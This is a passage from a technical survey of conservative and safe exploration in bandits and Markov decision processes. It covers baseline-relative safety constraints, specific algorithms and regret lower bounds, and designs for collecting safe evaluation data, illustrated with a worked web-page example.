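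If the effects of a page's parts add up, the company can learn that a page is safe before showing it to anyone. Suppose the default page succeeds with 50% of visitors, a new headline raises this to 55%, and a new picture lowers it to 45%. The page with both changes must then succeed with 50%. Once the company has measured the first three rates precisely, it can show the fourth page without drawing on the budget. The effects would not add up if, for example, the headline made sense with only one of the pictures.

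CLUCB, the conservative linear bandit of Kazerouni and colleagues, assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, which may describe the visitor as well as the page. It calculates a set of plausible weights from the rewards so far. Its safety test then uses the weights in this set that give the lowest total expected reward for the past trials and the proposed one.

### Loose bounds and a better choice of action

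Both algorithms often play the baseline for much longer than the constraint requires. To find out why, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a version of Conservative UCB that knew the true budget. Its regret was almost the same as unconstrained UCB's, while the real algorithm's was much higher. Most of the extra regret therefore came from loose lower bounds on the budget.

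They made two changes. First, to value past trials, the new algorithm adds up the rewards it collected and subtracts a single allowance for luck, instead of adding up a pessimistic estimate for each page. The single allowance is smaller than the separate ones combined because good and bad luck on different pages partly cancel. For ten pages with 100 visitors each, ten separate allowances add up to about three times the single allowance for all 1,000 visits.

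The second change applies when the proposed page fails the safety test. Conservative UCB then shows the default, even if another promising page would pass. The new algorithm instead shows the page with the highest upper bound among those that pass, unless the default's value is higher. The company can then keep learning in rounds where it would otherwise have learned nothing new.

The simulations used ten actions with random success rates between 25% and 75%, the fourth best as the baseline, and α = 0.05. Among 70 such problems, Garcelon and colleagues reported the one where their algorithm had the smallest advantage. Over a million rounds, the first change alone cut the regret of Conservative UCB by 43%, the second alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. In a linear problem with 30 actions and 100 features, regret fell by 38%, almost all of it because of the second change. They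 also used real ratings of 40 jokes to simulate recommendations to a new user, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline. In that simulation, the new algorithm had less than half the regret of CLUCB.

### Checking only from time to time

A manager may look at the results once a week rather than after every visit. The constraint then has to hold only at these checkpoints, and the algorithm can count the surplus it would earn by playing the baseline until the next one. If s rounds remain until that checkpoint, this adds s × α × V0 to the budget.

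With a checkpoint every 100 visits, the company could show all ten alternatives to its first ten visitors. In the worst case it loses 4.5, which the remaining 90 default visits exactly recover. The company needs the same 90 default visits as before, but it gets the information at the start. If some of the pages are good, it may not need all 90.

In a simulation of 20,000 rounds, the difference in regret between this algorithm and ordinary UCB shrank as the checkpoints became less frequent. Some difference remained even with a single check at the end, because the algorithm still used pessimistic estimates to reject actions. The method needs a known minimum time between checkpoints. If a check can come at any moment, the constraint must again hold in every round.

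### When actions change the state

Returning to the baseline starts rebuilding the budget immediately in a bandit, but in an MDP the baseline may first have to recover from the state in which the experiment ended. If a shop tries a new ordering policy that empties its shelves, the old policy has to restock before sales return to normal. Meanwhile, the constraint still compares the shop with one that used the old policy from the beginning and never ran out of stock.

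An inventory problem in Garcelon and colleagues' paper on MDPs shows the size of this effect. The baseline earned a reward of 0.565 per step in the long run, but starting from the worst stock level instead of the best could reduce its total reward by up to 0.651. With α = 0.05, each step under the baseline adds about 0.028 to the budget, so making up for one bad start would take about 23 steps.

The constraint is also harder to define. As the first section explained, no algorithm can guarantee the rewards it actually collects. A guarantee on each policy's long-run average reward would be too weak, because a policy with an excellent average can earn little in its first hundred steps. Because the learner sees only one run, it also cannot reliably estimate an average over every way the learning process might have gone. Garcelon and colleagues therefore constrain the expected reward of the sequence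 of policies the learner actually chose, which must reach the required level with high probability.

The CUCRL2 algorithm works in phases and uses one policy in each. At the start of a phase, it finds the models of the environment that are consistent with the data. It proposes the policy with the highest long-run average reward in any of these models, then tests that policy in the model where it does worst. For each phase, it also subtracts an allowance for starting in a bad state. A phase can last at most one step longer than the previous one, so the algorithm can limit the possible loss in advance. If the policy fails the test, the baseline runs for that phase, and the data it collects still improve the model.

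The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches any state from any other. This assumption excludes permanent damage, such as a robot that breaks and never walks again, so the guarantee doesn't cover the mistakes that would matter most. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough. The problem is much simpler if each episode starts over, because the budget is then a sum of policy values, as in a bandit.

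In the inventory problem, which had room for six items, CUCRL2 ran for 70,000 steps and never broke the constraint in the first 15,000, the only steps checked for violations. Without the safety test, the same algorithm broke it in a significant share of those 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

CUCRL2 needs a finite number of states, because it estimates the transitions from each one. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't estimate a model, so it also works with continuous states and actions. It estimates the value of each policy by importance sampling from all past episodes. The weight of an episode is its probability under that policy divided by its average probability under all the policies used so far. If a policy produced a tenth of the episodes, no weight used to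 evaluate it can exceed 10.

A new policy has no such limit, so Daoudi and colleagues cap the weights, which makes the estimate less noisy but biases it. They also have to assume that any policy the algorithm might choose overlaps enough with the policies before it. Without substantial overlap, the algorithm would have to try the policies almost one by one. They acknowledge that the method doesn't scale to high-dimensional problems.

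### Meeting the bar in every episode

Under a per-episode constraint, the learner can't use good performance in earlier episodes to offset later risk, so it has to limit the risk within each episode. Li and colleagues' StepMix algorithm does this by following the baseline for the first part of an episode and exploring in the rest.

Suppose an episode has three steps and a policy's value must be at least 2.2. The algorithm first finds an optimistic policy, as before. It then calculates a lower bound on the value of each of four candidate policies, which switch from the baseline to the optimistic policy at different points.

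| Steps under the baseline | Steps under the optimistic policy | Lower bound on value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | None | 2.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 1.9 |
| None | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.2 |

The boldest candidate that meets the bar explores only in step 3. The next one down explores in steps 2 and 3 but falls short. StepMix mixes the two, exploring in step 2 with probability

(2.3 − 2.2) / (2.3 − 1.9) = 0.25.

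The lower bound for the mixture is 0.75 × 2.3 + 0.25 × 1.9 = 2.2, which exactly meets the threshold. As the data accumulate, the lower bounds rise and exploration starts earlier in the episode. If no candidate meets the threshold, the learner uses the baseline throughout.

A second algorithm, EpsMix, randomly picks either the baseline or the optimistic policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Averaged over this random choice, the expected value still meets the required level, but in an episode that uses the optimistic policy, it may fall below that level. StepMix's guarantee is therefore more useful for a robot that could break.

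In the web page example, each episode has one step, and both algorithms reduce to the mixture from the first section, which shows an untried page with probability 0.1. If the page's lower bound later rises to 0.3, the probability can increase to (0.5 − 0.45)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

The guarantee requires finite numbers of states and actions, and a bar strictly below the baseline's value to leave room to explore. The learner must also have a baseline policy that it knows is safe, though it doesn't need to know that policy's value. If it has only records from an unknown safe policy, it can first learn a baseline from them, which takes on the order of H⁵SA/κ² episodes. Here H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and κ half the distance between the unknown policy's value and the bar. With three steps, five states, five actions and a distance of 0.2, the formula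 gives about 600,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Li and colleagues tested a random problem of this size, with ten runs for each setting. Neither algorithm broke the constraint, and both converged to the best policy, with EpsMix slightly faster. An unconstrained algorithm also converged but fell below the required performance in early episodes. Learning the baseline from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes made little difference, so the formula may be very pessimistic for problems this small.

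### A baseline whose value is uncertain

The web page calculations assumed that V0 is exactly 0.5. If the company has to estimate V0, a cautious test compares the lowest plausible value of the new page with the highest plausible value of the default. Such a test can reject even the baseline compared with itself, as in Petrik and colleagues' example. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows how much safety budget a conservative bandit loses by counting the same error twice in this way.

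Suppose the company tests an exact copy of its default page and knows only that their shared success rate is between 45% and 55%. The cautious test gives 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.55 = −0.045, so the copy appears to use up budget. In fact, each visit to the copy adds a tenth of that rate, or at least 0.045, to the budget.

Cheng instead calculates a lower bound on the difference between the new action's reward and (1 − α) times the baseline's. In a linear problem, a single set of plausible weights applies to both actions, so any error they share largely cancels. If the algorithm records a pessimistic value for each round and never revises it, early uncertainty permanently reduces the budget. Cheng's full method therefore also recalculates the total with the latest data and keeps the higher of the old and new bounds.

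The simulations had 20 past observations, 200 new rounds and 32 candidate actions in each round, with α = 0.05. The past observations covered either a variety of actions or only the baseline. Each figure is an average over 256 runs.

| Safety test | Rounds spent on the baseline, varied history | Gain over the baseline | Rounds spent on the baseline, baseline-only history | Gain over the baseline |
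|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 0.84% | 94.1% | 0.07% |
| Separate bounds, past recalculated | 81.6% | 1.24% | 83.8% | 0.25% |
| Bound on the difference | 19.4% | 5.57% | 91.8% | 0.11% |
| Bound on the difference, past recalculated | 0.5% | 6.06% | 12.1% | 1.90% |
| No safety test | 0% | 6.13% | 0% | 2.72% |

With a varied history, bounding the difference accounts for most of the improvement. If the company has tried only its baseline, that change alone hardly helps, because the records don't show how the other actions compare with it. The algorithm then also has to recalculate its estimates of the past as it learns. None of the methods with a safety test broke the constraint, while the one without a test broke it in 16.4% of runs with the baseline-only history. The rewards in these simulations were linear and did not drift, so the results test the method only under its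 own assumptions.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to rate each one. Developers use such comparisons to train language models, and search engines use them to improve rankings. A dueling bandit is a learner that shows a user two items at a time and observes only which one the user prefers. In the usual model, each item has a utility, and the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their utilities.

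Comparisons can show that one item is better than another but not how good either is, because users would make the same choices with the same probabilities if every utility rose by the same amount. This creates a problem for the safety budget. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) prove in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that applying CLUCB's safety test unchanged to comparison data can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does for a company that never leaves its default.

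In their example, the learner chooses from two items in each round, and the baseline is always the worse of the two, so no choice can break the constraint. With α = 0.1, the utilities lie between 0.5 and 0.725, and the learner knows the baseline's exact utility. But utilities between 0 and 0.225 would explain the comparisons equally well, so the test can never guarantee more than 0.225 for a new pair, while the constraint requires at least 0.45. The learner therefore falls back on the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, however long it runs. The proven minimum regret is small, about 0.0014 per round, but its total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

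The problem comes from the test, and Deb and colleagues point out that a different test would work. If the learner calculates how much better or worse the new pair is than the baseline, the unknown level cancels out, much as the shared error does in Cheng's method.

Their own algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, doesn't use absolute utilities. It scores each item by the probability that it would beat the best item available, so the highest possible score is 0.5. A pair gets the score of its better item, and the running total of these scores must stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's total. The learner has to know the baseline's score or bounds on it.

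The fallback to the baseline also has to change, because comparing the baseline with itself gives no information, and the learner would stop learning just when it was most uncertain. MaxInP-BC instead considers the items that might still be the best, picks the one whose comparison with the baseline would be most informative, and shows the two together. This pair always satisfies the safety constraint because it contains the baseline, although the user may see one poor option.

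In simulations with 50 items and ten features, the safety constraint (α = 0.05) required the total score to stay above 95% of the baseline's. Averaged over 50 runs of 10,000 rounds, an unconstrained algorithm's total score fell as low as 83.9% of the baseline's and stayed below 95% for roughly the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC's average never fell below 99.1%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of the unconstrained algorithm. Always choosing the baseline gave 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC.

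A second algorithm handles nonlinear utilities. In a test with α = 0.02, its average total score never fell below 101.4% of the baseline's, but its regret was 2.69 times that of its unconstrained counterpart. The counterpart started at 86.2% of the baseline's score and stayed below the required level for about 190 rounds.

The safety proofs do not cover these results, because Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms to be less cautious than the theory requires. For MaxInP-BC, they used confidence intervals only 5% as wide as the proof requires. They chose the settings on separate simulated problems, where they could check whether the constraint held. A company with real users would have to choose the width without that check, or accept the much slower exploration that comes with the full intervals.

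## How much performance the constraint costs during exploration

Each time a conservative learner falls back on a suboptimal baseline, its regret grows by Δ0, the gap in expected return between the best policy and the baseline. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on this extra regret that holds for any algorithm. Their proof uses only one fact about the unconstrained problem, so it applies to both bandits and MDPs.

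### Deriving the minimum price

Even without a safety constraint, every learning method has regret of at least ξ√n after n rounds on some problem. The factor ξ depends on how much there is to learn, and for a bandit with A actions it is proportional to √A.

Take only the rounds in which a conservative learner explores, meaning that it uses some policy other than the baseline, and suppose there have been n of them. The best policy would have earned n(V0 + Δ0) in these rounds, so the learner has earned at most n(V0 + Δ0) − ξ√n. The constraint requires n(1 − α)V0. The learner's shortfall is therefore at least

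n(1 − α)V0 − [n(V0 + Δ0) − ξ√n] = ξ√n − n(αV0 + Δ0).

The bar lies αV0 + Δ0 below the value of the best policy, so each exploratory round gives the learner that much room for error. At first the losses from learning outrun this room and the shortfall grows. Later the room grows faster, because it increases with n while the losses increase only with √n. Plotted against √n, the shortfall is a parabola. It peaks at √n = ξ/(2(αV0 + Δ0)), where it equals

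ξ² / (4(αV0 + Δ0)).

The constraint must hold at the peak too, so by then the learner must have covered this amount by playing the baseline. Each baseline play adds αV0 to the safety budget, so the learner needs at least ξ²/(4αV0(αV0 + Δ0)) of them. Each one costs Δ0 in regret, which makes the added regret

ξ²Δ0 / (4αV0(αV0 + Δ0)).

A learner could avoid the peak by exploring less, but it plays the baseline whenever it doesn't explore, so in a long deployment it would play the baseline even more often. Total regret over T rounds is therefore at least of the order of ξ√T (the learning term) or the expression above (the safety term), whichever is larger.

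In the running example, let ξ² = 10, one unit for each alternative page. With α = 0.1, the bar is 0.45, which is 0.15 below the best page's success rate. The shortfall peaks after 111 exploratory visits, whose average success rate is 0.30, or 0.15 below the bar.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the bar to the best page | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Exploratory visits at the peak | 111 | 227 |
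| Largest shortfall | 16.7 | 23.8 |
| Budget added by each default visit | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Default visits needed | 333 | 4,760 |
| Added regret | 33 | 476 |

The stricter constraint raises the largest shortfall by less than half. It lowers performance mainly because each default visit makes up only a tenth as much of the shortfall.

These figures show how the constraint's effect on regret varies with α, but they are not strict minimums. For eleven actions, the value of ξ that Yang and colleagues take from the bandit literature is √10/27, which would make ξ² and both regret figures 729 times smaller.

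### Long and short deployments

The safety term doesn't contain T. Once the learner has covered the largest shortfall, it can explore freely because its choices now satisfy the constraint on their own, on average. The learning term keeps growing as the square root of the number of visits.

| Visits | Learning term | Safety term, α = 0.1 | Safety term, α = 0.01 | Never leaving the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
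| 5,000 | 224 | 33 | 476 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 316 | 33 | 476 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 33 | 476 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,162 | 33 | 476 | 100,000 |

Over a million visits, even the stricter constraint adds only 15% to the learning term. Over 5,000 visits, the same constraint more than triples the total, to 700, and the company would lose less by keeping its default page. If the two terms equalled the actual regret, exploring would be better than keeping the default page after 1,000 visits with no constraint, after about 1,600 with α = 0.1 and after about 7,500 with α = 0.01.

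A company should therefore consider the length of the deployment when it chooses α. Wu and colleagues consider values of α that shrink as the deployment gets longer. With α = 1/T, the default page builds up the same small budget over the whole deployment, however long that is. Over 10,000 visits the budget is 0.5, about enough for one trial of an unproven page. With α = 1/√T, the safety term grows at the same rate as the learning term, so if α is much smaller than that, the safety term accounts for most of the lost performance.

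The effect of a change in α also depends on the baseline gap, Δ0. When αV0 is much smaller than Δ0, the safety term is close to ξ²/(4αV0), so halving α doubles it. Halving α roughly quadruples the term when αV0 is much larger than Δ0, though the term is smaller to begin with. With α = 0, visits to the default add nothing to the budget, so a learner with no proven alternative can never begin exploring.

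### Good baselines and bad alternatives

If the baseline is already the best policy, Δ0 is zero and so is the safety term. The learner still has to play the baseline many times before it can explore, but it loses no reward by doing so. With α = 0.1, if the best page succeeded 51% of the time, the company would need 833 default visits and would lose 8 successes in total. If the best page succeeded 90% of the time, the company would need only 111 default visits but would lose 44 successes. However large the gap, the loss at this α stays below ξ²/(4αV0), or 50.

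The performance lost to the constraint also depends on the alternatives. Wu and colleagues' proof for Conservative UCB gives a limit on the budget the algorithm can use on each page, counting both real losses and its pessimistic estimates. For the running example, the limits are as follows, where L is a logarithmic factor and small constants are left out.

| Success rate of the page | Most budget it can use |
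|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3 × L |
| 20% | 11.3 × L |
| 40% | 15 × L |
| 55% | 2.5 × L |

A page that never works loses the most per visit, but the algorithm soon stops showing it. A page at 40% is just below the bar, so it takes much longer to rule out. The page at 55% is above the bar and adds to the true budget, so it uses up guaranteed budget only while the algorithm is unsure how good it is.

### Algorithms that match the minimum

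If an unconstrained learner has regret of at most C√n after n rounds, the parabola bounds its shortfall at C²/(4(αV0 + Δ0)). A company can therefore play the baseline until the budget covers this amount, then run the learner without further checks. Yang and colleagues call this method Budget-Exploration. Its regret matches the lower bound, up to constants and logarithmic factors, when C is of the same order as ξ.

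BudgetFirst, the simpler method from the previous section, first makes enough default visits to cover the learner's regret over the whole deployment. It needs 6,300 default visits for a deployment of 10,000 and would need about 63,000 for a deployment of a million. With C² = 10, Budget-Exploration needs 333 default visits for either deployment. BudgetFirst's calculation ignores the room for error that each exploratory visit adds. In this example, that room makes up for all past losses after 444 exploratory visits.

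Budget-Exploration requires the company to know Δ0, and hence the value of the best policy, which it is trying to find. Yang and colleagues' second algorithm doesn't need Δ0 because it checks lower confidence bounds before each exploratory round, as Conservative UCB does. For standard learners, the total error in these bounds also grows in proportion to √n. This error makes the parabola taller without changing its shape, so the safety term keeps the same order.

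The table compares results for four kinds of problem, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. G stands for Δ0/(αV0(αV0 + Δ0)), A is the number of actions, d the number of features, S the number of states and H the number of steps per episode.

| Problem | Minimum learning term | Minimum safety term | Safety term of the new algorithms | Safety term of earlier algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
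| Bandit | √(AT) | A × G | A × G | A/(αV0) |
| Linear bandit | d√T | d² × G | d² × G | d² × G |
| Tabular MDP | √(H³SAT) | H³SA × G | H³SA × G | H⁵S²A × G |
| Low-rank MDP | √(d²H³T) | d²H³ × G | d³H⁴ × G | None |

For bandits, Wu and colleagues' earlier bound for Conservative UCB does not fall to zero as the baseline approaches the best policy. For linear bandits, the lower bound shows that the algorithms of Kazerouni and colleagues and of Garcelon and colleagues were already as good as possible, up to constants and logarithms. The largest improvement is for tabular MDPs, which have few enough states to list. Their safety term falls by a factor of S × H², where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps. With 25 states and ten steps, that factor is 2,500.

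A low-rank MDP may have infinitely many states, but its rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The upper and lower bounds for low-rank MDPs don't match. The algorithm's learning term, √(d³H⁴T), is also above the minimum, and Yang and colleagues note that closing this gap is an open problem even without a constraint.

The same relative constraint can require a learner to follow the baseline far more often in an MDP. Suppose a problem has 25 states, four actions and ten steps, with V0 = 5, Δ0 = 1 and α = 0.1. V0 and Δ0 are ten times their values in the web page example and α is the same, but ξ² is H³SA, or 100,000. The learner needs about 33,000 baseline episodes, compared with 333 default visits in the web page example.

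### The first lower bound

Wu and colleagues had earlier proved a lower bound for bandits with K alternatives: the regret is at least the larger of K/(51.5 × αV0) and √(KT)/7.2. The first term, which comes from the safety constraint, agrees up to a constant with Yang and colleagues' result on the problems used in Wu and colleagues' proof. It looks stronger because it lacks the factor Δ0/(αV0 + Δ0), which is always below 1, but Yang and colleagues show that this factor is above 0.9 in all of those problems. In the running example, the factor is 0.95 with α = 0.01 but only 0.67 with α = 0.1.

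The safety part of the bound also applies only when the constraint is very strict. With ten alternatives, V0 = 0.5 and 10,000 visits, α has to be below about 0.9%. Above that, the learning part is larger, so the bound gives no information about how much the safety constraint reduces performance.

Wu and colleagues' proof uses the constraint only in the last round, so the worst-case performance loss in this strict range applies even to a company that checks its total only once, at the end.

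### Guarantees on the rewards actually received

All these results concern expected rewards. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, require the rewards actually received to stay above the bar, with certainty. The first section explained why nobody can promise this for a web page that fails half the time. Du and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the default action pays a known, fixed amount, as a bank deposit does. (A reward that varies within a known range above zero also works.)

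Their algorithm explores whenever the total reward would stay above the required minimum even if the next reward were zero. Because it counts the rewards actually received rather than pessimistic estimates, it can explore earlier. They prove that the constraint adds a fixed amount to the expected regret, whereas the corresponding term in Wu and colleagues' bound grows with the logarithm of T. The fixed amount is still roughly proportional to 1/α.

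Deb and colleagues simulated learning from comparisons and found that their algorithm for nonlinear utilities had extra regret mainly where the unconstrained learner was breaking the constraint.

### When every round must meet the bar

A per-episode, or stage-wise, constraint prevents a learner from saving up budget, but in an ideal case it loses no more performance than the conservative constraint. Suppose the company knew that a page succeeds 30% of the time. Under the stage-wise constraint, it could then show the page to a quarter of visitors, as in the previous section, which means three default visits for every trial. Under the conservative constraint, each trial uses 0.15 of the budget, and three default visits restore it. So 111 trials require 333 default visits under either constraint.

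In practice, these success rates are unknown. The learner has to prove that each round is safe, and it cannot use the surplus from a page that did well to offset a loss in a later round.

In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, the actions are points in a continuous space, such as doses of several drugs. Until the learner has enough data, it takes the baseline action plus a small random deviation. The deviation is proportional to α and small enough to be safe in any direction. With a baseline reward of 0.5 and unknown weights of length at most 1, it makes up 3.3% of the action for α = 0.1 and 0.33% for α = 0.01. A deviation one tenth as large has one tenth the effect on the reward, but the noise stays the same, so the learner needs about a hundred times as many rounds to measure the effect.

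For small α, the paper's bound on the number of cautious rounds grows as 1/α² if the baseline is known to be worse than the best action by some minimum amount, and as 1/α⁴ without such a minimum. The safety term for the conservative constraint grows only as 1/α. The paper has no matching lower bound, so a better method might reduce the difference.

The paper sums up its result as "Safety is cheap", because the regret from cautious rounds grows only logarithmically with T. That is true for a fixed α and a long deployment. The experiments used two features, 100 cooperating learners and very little noise, with α between 0.1 and 0.4. The reported average rewards stayed above the required level in the tests of different networks, and stricter constraints led to higher regret.

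*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* uses the same kind of deviation for many related tasks. The constraint enters its regret bound only through a factor of √(ρ² − ρ + 1), where ρ is the share of the random deviation in the action. This factor stays between 0.87 and 1, so the constraint seems to add almost no regret if, as the analysis assumes, the features of the chosen actions are independent draws from a normal distribution. Such features already vary in every direction, which is not the case for a company that always shows the same default page. The paper calls the assumption restrictive after the first phase of learning.

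### A fixed allowance against an adversary

The conservative constraint permits a loss that grows with time. After a million visits with α = 0.1, the company may be up to 50,000 successes behind its default page. An additive constraint caps the total loss relative to the baseline at a fixed amount, however many rounds there are.

Researchers have studied additive constraints mainly in adversarial settings, where the rewards may follow any pattern, including one an opponent chooses to defeat the learner. Even the conservative constraint can reduce performance more in these settings than when success rates are fixed. Wu and colleagues' algorithm for adversarial settings has a penalty of order K/(αV0)², compared with K/(αV0) for fixed success rates. In the running example, that is 4,000 instead of 200, ignoring logarithms. They leave open whether the difference is unavoidable.

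A learner cannot satisfy an additive constraint and still learn if the baseline always takes the same action. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) cite Lattimore's 2015 result that a learner with constant loss relative to a single action cannot have sublinear regret relative to all the others. For example, an allowance of one success covers only two trials of a page that might never work.

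Müller and colleagues show that learning becomes possible if the baseline takes every action with probability at least δ. Their algorithm plays a mixture of the baseline and an ordinary learner, starting with a tiny weight on the learner. When the estimates show that the baseline is doing badly enough, the algorithm doubles the weight and restarts the learner. With four phases, for example, the learner can lose at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 units to the baseline in turn, and it leaves a phase only after gaining as many units as that phase's limit. If it reaches the fourth phase, it has gained 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and can lose at most 8, so the net loss is at most 1. This limit holds for any number of phases, and because the estimates are unbiased, it also holds for the true expected loss.

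Regret relative to the best action is then of order √T/δ, and Müller and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than about √(T/δ). They can match this lower bound when the reward distributions are fixed. The safety requirement therefore multiplies the learning term, whereas the conservative constraint only adds a fixed amount to it. If a company shows each of ten alternatives to 1% of visitors, δ is 0.01. Over a million visits, the lower bound is about 10,000, compared with about 3,300 for an unconstrained learner, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

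The guarantee is relative to a baseline that already explores. Showing alternatives to 10% of visitors could reduce successes per visit by up to 0.05 compared with always showing the default page, which is exactly the loss the conservative constraint would permit with α = 0.1. For a company that starts from a fixed page, the guarantee doesn't count the loss from switching to the exploring baseline.

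Müller and colleagues tested their algorithm on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, using a strategy that cannot lose on average as the baseline. In matches of 1,000 rounds, repeated five times, the algorithm did not lose money to either the baseline strategy or an ordinary learner. Against two opponents with particular weaknesses, it played cautiously at first and then won at nearly the best possible rate. The ordinary learner also learned to exploit these opponents, but lost money first.

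*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the approach to choices made of several parts, such as a route made of roads, where the learner observes the delay on each road it uses. The baseline has to use every road sometimes, but it might never use the best route. The learner doesn't need to know how long the deployment will last or whether it faces an opponent.

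In exchange, the permitted loss to the baseline grows with the logarithm of T. If routes have up to five roads, each with a delay of at most 1, and the baseline uses every road at least 10% of the time, Hu and colleagues' bound on the expected loss is 210 after 10,000 trips and 280 after a million. Regret relative to the best route is of order √(T/δ), times logarithmic factors, when an opponent chooses the delays. It grows only with powers of log T when delays follow a fixed distribution and one route is best. Some regret beyond √T is unavoidable in the adversarial case, because an earlier result rules out combining regret of order √T with a logarithmic loss to the baseline.

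### Finding the best option with a regret allowance

Sometimes a company wants to identify the best page and then stop experimenting. For this case, *SHPRR* (Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer, 2026) gives the learner a fixed regret allowance and a maximum number of trials. Each trial reduces the allowance by the baseline's average reward minus the reward received, so a successful trial increases it. The learner never plays the baseline. A smaller allowance raises the chance of choosing the wrong page.

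Their algorithm builds on sequential halving, which tries all the remaining options equally often, discards the worse half and repeats. As bad options are discarded, the average trial loses less performance. Suppose one page succeeds with 60% of visitors and nine with 20%. Compared with a 50% success rate, a trial loses 0.26 successes on average with all ten pages and 0.1 when only the best page and one other remain.

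An equal split of the allowance between phases doesn't account for this change. Nouli and colleagues give each phase a share proportional to the number of remaining options raised to a power between 0 and 1. If the allowance is 100 and four phases have ten, five, three and two pages, an equal split gives the first phase 25, or about 10 visits per page. With a power of 1, the first phase gets 50, or about 19 visits per page. The last phase then gets 10 instead of 25, which still allows about 50 visits to each of its two pages.

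When the allowance is the limiting factor, Nouli and colleagues' upper bound on the probability of error falls exponentially as the allowance grows. They have no matching lower bound, because good options replenish the allowance and the usual proof techniques don't apply. Their proof is for a variant that uses only the current phase's data for each decision, while the version they tested uses all the data so far.

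In the simulations, the baseline was close to the best option, so nearly every option used up some of the allowance on average. In one artificial problem, with 500 runs per method, the new algorithm found the best option 93% of the time with a power of 0.9, compared with 53% for an equal split. Two other methods, which stopped when the allowance ran out, succeeded 46% and 3% of the time. In another problem, one option was far better than the rest, which were equally bad. One of those two methods did best there, at 99.8%, while the new algorithm reached about 90%. A power of 0.5 was usually a good choice, and with it the algorithm found the best campaign in 72% of runs on data from an advertising company.

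## Collecting evaluation data under a baseline safety constraint

The most accurate way to measure a policy can involve taking harmful actions often, because those actions may also have the noisiest rewards. A safety constraint limits how often the analyst can take them, which makes the measurement less accurate. The simplest case is a bandit with a fixed data-collecting policy.

### Mixing exploration into the baseline

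A common way to collect varied data safely is to follow the baseline for most visitors and choose actions at random for the rest. With α = 0.2, 80% of visitors get the baseline and 20% a random action. This mixture is safe as long as rewards cannot be negative. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) shows that it can waste data.

They look for a fixed behaviour policy b that earns at least (1 − α) × V0 when nobody knows anything about the average rewards except that they lie between 0 and 1. (In their paper, α is the fraction of baseline performance to keep, so their 0.8 is 0.2 here.) The requirement reduces to a floor for each action:

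b(a) ≥ (1 − α) × π₀(a),

where π₀ is the baseline. If b fell below the floor for some action, it would break the constraint in a world where only that action ever succeeds.

The floors add up to 1 − α, which leaves a probability of α to distribute freely. Zhu and Kveton use it to make the rarest action as common as possible, because the rarest action can have the largest importance weights. Their method, water-filling, gives every action its floor and then raises the lowest probabilities together until the free probability runs out.

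In their example, the baseline takes three actions with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With α = 0.2, the floors are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, which leaves 0.2 of free probability. Raising the first action to 0.24 uses 0.16 of this, and the first two actions share the remaining 0.04. The last column shows how many visits are needed, by Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate any one target policy to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

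| Behaviour policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% baseline, 20% random | 14.7% | 30.7% | 54.7% | 8,600 |
| Best safe mixture (55% baseline, 45% random) | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% | 4,400 |
| Water-filling | 26% | 26% | 48% | 2,700 |

The best mixture can follow the baseline only 55% of the time because the random part also takes the third action. The mixture still takes the second action more often than necessary.

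If the baseline's probabilities take at most two different values, a well-chosen mixture is as good as water-filling. The web company's baseline meets this condition because it always shows the default page. With α = 0.1, either method shows each of the ten alternatives to 1% of visitors. Measuring an alternative then takes about nine times as many visits as it would if the company divided its visitors equally among the eleven pages.

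Prior knowledge about the rewards loosens the floors. Suppose the company knows that the default succeeds with 50% of visitors and that every alternative succeeds with at least 30%. As in the earlier per-episode example, it can then show alternatives to a quarter of visitors, so each alternative gets 2.5% of visitors instead of 1%. In general, Zhu and Kveton start from an interval for each action's average reward. In the worst case, every action chosen more often than its floor has the lowest reward in its interval, and every action chosen less often has the highest. They convert the requirement to be safe in this worst case into a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

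With many unrelated actions, even the best design spreads its visits thinly, so Zhu and Kveton also give a version for linear bandits.

### Designs for comparing one policy with the baseline

Water-filling prepares for any target policy. A company often has one candidate in mind and wants to know how much better it is than the baseline. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, design the data collection for that comparison. Their method, SEPEC, multiplies each reward by the difference between the two policies' probabilities, divided by b(a). The variance of the estimated difference in value is then

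(1/n) × { Σ [π(a) − π₀(a)]² × [σ(a)² + r(a)²] / b(a) − [V(π) − V0]² },

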